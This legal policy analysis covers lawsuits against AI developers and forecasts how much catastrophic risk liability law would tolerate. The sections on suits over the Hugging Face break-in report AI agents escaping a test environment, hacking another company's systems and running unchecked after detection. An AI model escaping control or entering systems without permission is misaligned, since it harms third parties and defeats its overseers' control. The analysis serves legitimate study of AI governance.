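K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, said that Instagram and YouTube had been designed to hook her as a child and had damaged her mental health. Section 230, a federal statute, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers attacked design features such as endless scrolling. Meta blamed troubles in her family, but the jurors only had to find that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, not the only cause. OpenAI could also raise Section 230, but the defence fits less well because ChatGPT writes its own replies.

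New Mexico sued Meta under the state's consumer protection law and did not have to prove what had happened to any one child. The jury found that Meta had misled people about the safety of its platforms, and the state could collect up to $5,000 for each violation. Meta later agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). The size of the settlement reflects the cost of facing thousands of claims more than the strength of any one of them.

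### Suits over the agents that broke into other companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack has led to at least two suits focused on such break-ins, neither brought by Hugging Face.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a non-profit group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco at the end of September over its agents' hack of Hugging Face. LASST wants an order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computers without permission, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) reports that LASST relies on California's computer crime statute and its Unfair Competition Law. The computer crime statute lets the owner of a computer sue, but LASST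 does not own Hugging Face's computers. The statute also covers people who *knowingly* enter a system without permission, and a court would have to decide whose knowledge counts when no employee told the agents to break in.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the first state suit over the attacks. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and misled consumers about its safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

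Bonta says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that this does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. In one alleged episode on 20 September, OpenAI detected an escaped agent within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. If Bonta can prove that, it would support a simple negligence-style argument that OpenAI should have had an automatic stop, which is a cheap precaution.

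The state wants up to $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If the court counts each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two entities would owe at most $400,000 combined. But California courts have sometimes counted each deceived consumer as a separate violation, and ten million deceived consumers would raise the maximum to $25 billion for each entity. An injunction could matter more than either amount, since the state is also asking the court to control how OpenAI tests its models.

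### Asking a judge to stop AI development

Two federal judges have rejected attempts to litigate AI's danger to society as a whole. One of them, in the California case *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), accepted that AI might raise grave concerns but told the plaintiffs that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, asked the US District Court for the District of Hawaii to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted comprehensive safety measures. Judge Jill Otake dismissed the case for lack of standing. Hunt had listed harms that "could" or "may" befall Hawaii's jobs, tourism and culture, and she found them too speculative and no more personal to him than to any other resident. His expertise in AI safety did not change that. Otake also doubted that the order would help, because other companies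 could still offer comparable systems. She allowed him to amend most of his claims.

Later claimants have chosen state courts, which set their own rules on standing. On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups asked the San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing new frontier models. National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants* reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harm. LASST makes the same claim about the Hugging Face attack.

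The wording is probably deliberate. California's Unfair Competition Law requires a private claimant to have lost money or property, and in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending resources to counter a threat to its existing mission. The cost of the lawsuit itself does not count. The groups would have had a harder time in federal court, because the U.S. Supreme Court said in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organisation cannot establish standing simply by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions.

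The groups also quote the companies' leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at one in four. His estimate helps show that the danger was foreseeable, but a judge could do little with it as a measure of risk. It covers the whole technology over an unstated period, and it does not show how much an order against five American companies would reduce the danger.

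State governments do not have to show that they lost money. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and in September it asked for a temporary injunction against developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, and OpenAI had by then voluntarily paused training of its most capable models. Eight more states sued in October, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they also want to restrict models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI ensures that the models are aligned with human values. A judge would have to define that phrase in testable terms, because a company must be able to tell which actions would put it in contempt of court.

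Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI reached a jury, but nobody had to decide whether the company's technology was dangerous. Musk, who has long warned about AI, objected to OpenAI's shift towards profit. On 18 May 2026 nine jurors in Oakland took less than two hours to conclude that he had sued too late, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). The judge accepted the verdict, and Musk said he would appeal.

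### How much risk these decisions tolerate

None of these decisions specifies an acceptable probability of harm. Conway required only a foreseeable risk for a developer to owe a duty, and she did not decide how much precaution would satisfy that duty. The juries did consider that question, but juries don't explain their verdicts. Tesla knows that one jury thought its precautions inadequate, but not which additional precaution would have been enough. Other developers can learn even less from the Character.AI settlement, because its terms are secret and it sets no precedent.

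The successful private claimants were also identifiable people, or their families, who said a product had already hurt them. Hunt had no such injury, and his case failed before the court considered whether the danger was acceptable. Otake remarked that OpenAI did not appear to dispute that using AI carries risks.

By early December 2026, no court had ruled in a reported decision on whether a developer may impose a catastrophic risk. The motion in Florida and the suits in San Francisco could produce the first such ruling, but judges could instead decide them on standing, on misleading advertising or on the break-ins that have already happened.

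## What level of risk litigation would allow frontier AI developers

No court has said how likely a catastrophe must be before a developer has to hold back a model, so this forecast rests on three premises about how courts and companies behave. Courts will ask whether a developer took the right precautions rather than set a permitted probability. The threat of damages will influence a company only up to the amount it can lose. That threat will also sometimes make a company less willing to find out how dangerous its model is. If all three are right, litigation will limit common injuries fairly strictly but do little to limit the worst catastrophes.

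### What would count as enough precaution

The developers' court papers support the first premise. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. Each developer said it had taken reasonable precautions. In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI called its testing thorough and said the model had passed. A jury can decide whether such testing was good enough without estimating how often the model does harm.

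The developer's safety framework will be important evidence because it records the dangers the company foresaw, the tests it thought necessary and the results that should stop a release. American courts generally treat a company's internal rules as evidence of reasonable care, not as the legal standard. A developer that broke its framework could therefore argue that the framework required more than reasonable care. In SB 53, California's legislature found that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", and claimants will surely cite this finding.

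Courts also consider what rival developers do. If four of five leading developers test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, the fifth needs a good reason for not doing so. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that one company's carelessness can weaken its competitors' incentives to be careful, and in such a small industry one or two companies can change the custom.

In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue that negligence law already gives voluntary standards legal force. They rely on guidance from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which advises developers to "devise a plan to halt development or deployment" of a system that poses unacceptable risk. In their view, a developer without such a plan would be liable for any damage that follows, and many leading laboratories already fall short.

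NIST lets organisations apply its guidance as suits their needs and resources, and a court would treat it only as evidence of what reasonable developers do. If a developer had no plan for a halt, a claimant would also have to show that having one would have prevented the injury. It would not have done so if managers had considered the risk acceptable and therefore not used the plan, and NIST leaves that judgement to them. The guidance would still make it hard for a developer to say that nobody expected it to prepare for a halt.

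*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests using an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. That would give a court something concrete to examine, but a system's safeguards don't show whether the company tested the system for long enough or protected its weights from theft.

### Pauses as proof that waiting was possible

Events in 2026 weaken any argument by a developer that competition made delay impractical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

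A jury might not hear about all of this. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a claimant from using safety measures taken after an injury to prove that the defendant was negligent or its product defective. Without the rule, companies might put off fixing a danger for fear of seeming at fault. Because the rule covers only measures taken after the injury in dispute, it would probably keep OpenAI's August pause out of a federal negligence case about the July break-in at Hugging Face, but not out of one about an injury in 2027.

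A court may admit evidence of a later measure to show that a precaution was feasible, but only if the defendant disputes this. A developer can therefore keep the evidence out by conceding that it could have waited and arguing that the delay would have cost too much. Most federal courts exclude only the defendant's own later measures, so a claimant could still point to a rival's pause. California has a similar rule for negligence, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule does not apply to strict product liability. This could matter in the San Francisco suits against OpenAI if the judge decides that ChatGPT is a product.

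Even when a jury hears about a pause, the pause proves only that a company could stop for that long. The claimant must still show that the benefits of delaying the model that caused the injury would have outweighed the burdens.

### Whether a weaker pledge lowers the bar

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

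This change should not affect what the law requires, because a company cannot lower the standard of reasonable care by promising less. But claimants can no longer make the simple argument that Anthropic broke its word. If other developers follow, industry custom will weaken too. Claimants could still cite the old pledge as evidence that Anthropic once thought a pause was practicable, and the pauses later in 2026 as evidence that it was right.

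A developer might also cite competition in its defence. It could argue that a pause would have lost it customers, but most of them would have gone to rivals, so society would have lost much less than the company. The developer would have a better argument if a rival was about to release an equally dangerous model, because a pause would then have prevented little harm. Judges may resist even that argument, because it would let every developer justify not pausing by pointing to the others' recklessness.

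### What a company can lose

Suppose that a precaution costs $1 billion and would remove the risk of a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. (The figures are assumptions.) Society should buy the precaution if the chance of the disaster is above:

$1 billion ÷ $10 trillion = one in 10,000

A developer with only $100 billion at stake cannot lose more than that. If it cares only about money, it buys the precaution when the chance is above:

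$1 billion ÷ $100 billion = one in 100

Between those two levels, it is cheaper for the company to skip a precaution that society needs. At a risk of one in 200, the precaution would prevent $50 billion of expected damage but save the company only $500 million.

If a life is valued at $13 million, a $10 trillion disaster is equivalent to about 770,000 deaths, and a 1 in 100 chance of that disaster is equivalent to about 7,700 expected deaths.

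The company's threshold rises further if the victims might be unable to prove that its model caused the disaster:

| Chance that the victims would win | Risk above which the company buys the precaution |
|---|---|
| 100% | One in 100 |
| 50% | One in 50 |
| 25% | One in 25 |
| 10% | One in 10 |

Proportional recovery would largely solve this problem. If a court found a 10 percent probability that the model caused the harm and awarded 10 percent of the damages, the company would owe $1 trillion, which would still take everything it had.

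Victims could also lose because the damage is so large. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider such liability unfair or bad for society. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), which Ramakrishnan cites, the California Supreme Court held that employers had no duty to prevent COVID-19 from spreading to workers' families, partly because of how such a duty would affect the community.

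The example assumes that the precaution removes the whole risk. If it only halved the risk, society should buy it when the risk exceeded one in 5,000. The company would buy it above one in 50 under strict liability, but above one in 100 under negligence if a court accepted the precaution as reasonable care. Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence law, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that good safety practice offers some protection from ruin.

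In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) treats developers' limited assets as less of a problem than the race for market share and founders' overconfidence. Trout asked which developers could survive a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, while several start-ups probably could not. But the disaster in the example is 500 times larger than that claim, and no company could pay for it.

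A richer company has more reason to be careful. Trout gives OpenAI's valuation in March 2025 as $300 billion, and Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If its owners had that much to lose, they would buy the precaution only if the risk exceeded one in 1,400, which is still about seven times the level at which society should buy it.

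Ramakrishnan also cites research which found that lawsuits deter companies more through harm to their reputations than through the money they might have to pay. This helps prevent ordinary injuries, but a company already certain to go bankrupt has little reputation left to protect. He warns that a company facing ruin might even take bigger risks while it waits for judgment, because a great success could save it and another disaster would cost its owners almost nothing.

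### When ignorance is cheaper

Test results can help a claimant show that a model was able to cause an injury. They can also show that the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan therefore expects liability to discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. He considers this especially worrying for frontier AI, because society depends on developers to discover new dangers.

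Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and the company could fix it for $5 million. The expected damage is $10 million, so the fix is worthwhile. Suppose also that the victims would have an 80 percent chance of winning in court if the company's files contained a report on the flaw, and a 20 percent chance if they didn't.

A company that finds the flaw expects to pay $8 million in damages if it leaves the flaw alone, so it spends $5 million to fix it. A company that never tests for the flaw expects to pay only $2 million, so it does better not to test, even if the test is free.

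In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, the Fifth Circuit held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. In the example, if failing to test raised the victims' chance of winning above 50 percent, staying ignorant of the danger would cost more than fixing it.

Deliberate ignorance can also count as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule to defendants who believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. A court could reason similarly about a developer that cancelled a test because it expected bad results. Viscusi's mock jurors were also willing to punish a carmaker that had done no risk analysis.

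These answers work best for dangers that other developers already test for. It is much harder to call a company careless for not inventing a new test, yet new tests are what society most needs from the people who understand these models. Strict liability would not remove the incentive to stay ignorant either, because evidence of fault could still lead to punitive damages.

Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about record-keeping. They cite research on nuclear operators, based partly on the views of judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thorough documentation can significantly reduce liability. This is compatible with Ramakrishnan's concern, because records help a company that fixed the dangers it found but hurt one that ignored them. Developers therefore have the least reason to investigate the dangers that would be most expensive to fix.

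### Proposed repairs

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on a developer that injures someone if it did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident or did not hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, the company's officers and directors could be personally liable if it had hired no independent investigators, or if it had left out a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the disaster.

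Extra damages have no effect on a company that is already bankrupt, but personal liability would make executives pay when they might otherwise keep their fortunes. The rule about rivals' precautions would also stop a developer from defending itself by pointing to the least careful company in the industry. Ramakrishnan still doubts that any change to liability would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt.

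Weil proposes making developers pay for an uninsurable disaster before it happens, by awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a weakness in an AI system has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster, so the expected damage is $1 billion a year. The same weakness also causes a $100 million accident about once every ten years. To make the developer pay for the larger risk, a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages for each smaller accident, which a company worth $100 billion could pay.

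A punitive award 100 times the compensation would almost certainly face a constitutional challenge. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it explained that the potential harm that counts is harm to the claimant. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill would not be parties to the case. A fine paid to the state would avoid that rule, though the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

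Weil's method also requires an estimate of the disaster's probability, the number courts are least able to determine. It would give developers another reason to hide near misses, and it would yield no damages if the first serious accident was the catastrophe itself.

Trout's remedy is compulsory insurance. Existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts and the failure of critical infrastructure, so AI catastrophes are largely uninsured. Trout would require only the few leading developers to carry insurance, about $2 billion or more each, against a specified list of catastrophes. They could not use a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Insurers would probably not voluntarily offer much more than $500 million of this cover, so the developers would have to form a mutual insurer, which its policyholders own, or the government would have to force insurers to share the risk.

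A $2 billion policy would pay for 0.02 percent of a $10 trillion disaster. The main benefit of insurance would come from the insurer checking its customers' safety. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its premiums based on the results.

Trout reports an objection from the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff, who studied cyber insurance and expect insurers to struggle to price one AI company's risk against another's. Trout accepts that this will be difficult, but replies that insurers can charge by the scale of a company's operations and refuse cover to one that lacks basic safeguards. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, which did not fund the research.)

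In negligence cases, courts look to industry standards when they decide how much care the law requires, so a single insurer covering every leading developer could save money by keeping those standards low. Trout therefore thinks compulsory insurance would work better with strict liability.

### The forecast

For frequent harms to individuals, such as fatal medical advice from a chatbot, litigation will probably push developers to adopt known safeguards that cost less than the harm they prevent. Suppose a model gives each of its 100 million users a one in a million chance of death each year. It would kill about 100 people a year, so a safeguard that prevented every death would be worth up to $1.3 billion annually. Each user's risk over 45 years is about one in 22,000, far below OSHA's threshold of one in a thousand, but a jury could still find the company negligent for leaving out a safeguard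 worth more than it cost. Litigation would still allow harm that no affordable safeguard would prevent and harm that victims cannot trace to the model.

We are fairly confident in this part of the forecast, because the largest developers can pay such claims and juries have already held companies liable over driver-assistance software and social media. It could prove wrong if appeals courts treat chatbots' replies as protected speech.

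For large disasters that a developer could still pay for, the risk that litigation would allow depends mostly on how often victims could prove their case. If a $1 billion precaution would prevent a $20 billion disaster, it is worth buying when the risk of that disaster is above one in 20. A developer that expected victims to win half the time would buy it only when the risk was above one in 10, so the law would tolerate about twice as much risk as it should. The gap would be wider for models that anyone can download, since their use is harder to trace. We can be only moderately confident in this conclusion because no court has tried such a case against an AI developer, and judges could relax the rules on causation or decide that the developer owed no duty to so many people.

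Damages cannot limit the risk of a disaster that would leave no courts to award them. Even if the courts survived a $10 trillion disaster, a developer with $100 billion to lose would have no financial reason to buy a $1 billion precaution unless the risk was above one in 100, or one in 10 if the victims were unlikely to win. The remaining limits are regulation, the developers' own wish to survive, and court orders obtained before any harm occurs, though no reported decision had granted such an order by early December 2026.

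The threat of damages very likely won't keep this kind of risk down to a level society should accept. Any figure for the risk developers will actually take is highly uncertain, because the risk depends on their own choices, future regulation and whether a judge grants one of the injunctions now being sought in Florida and California.
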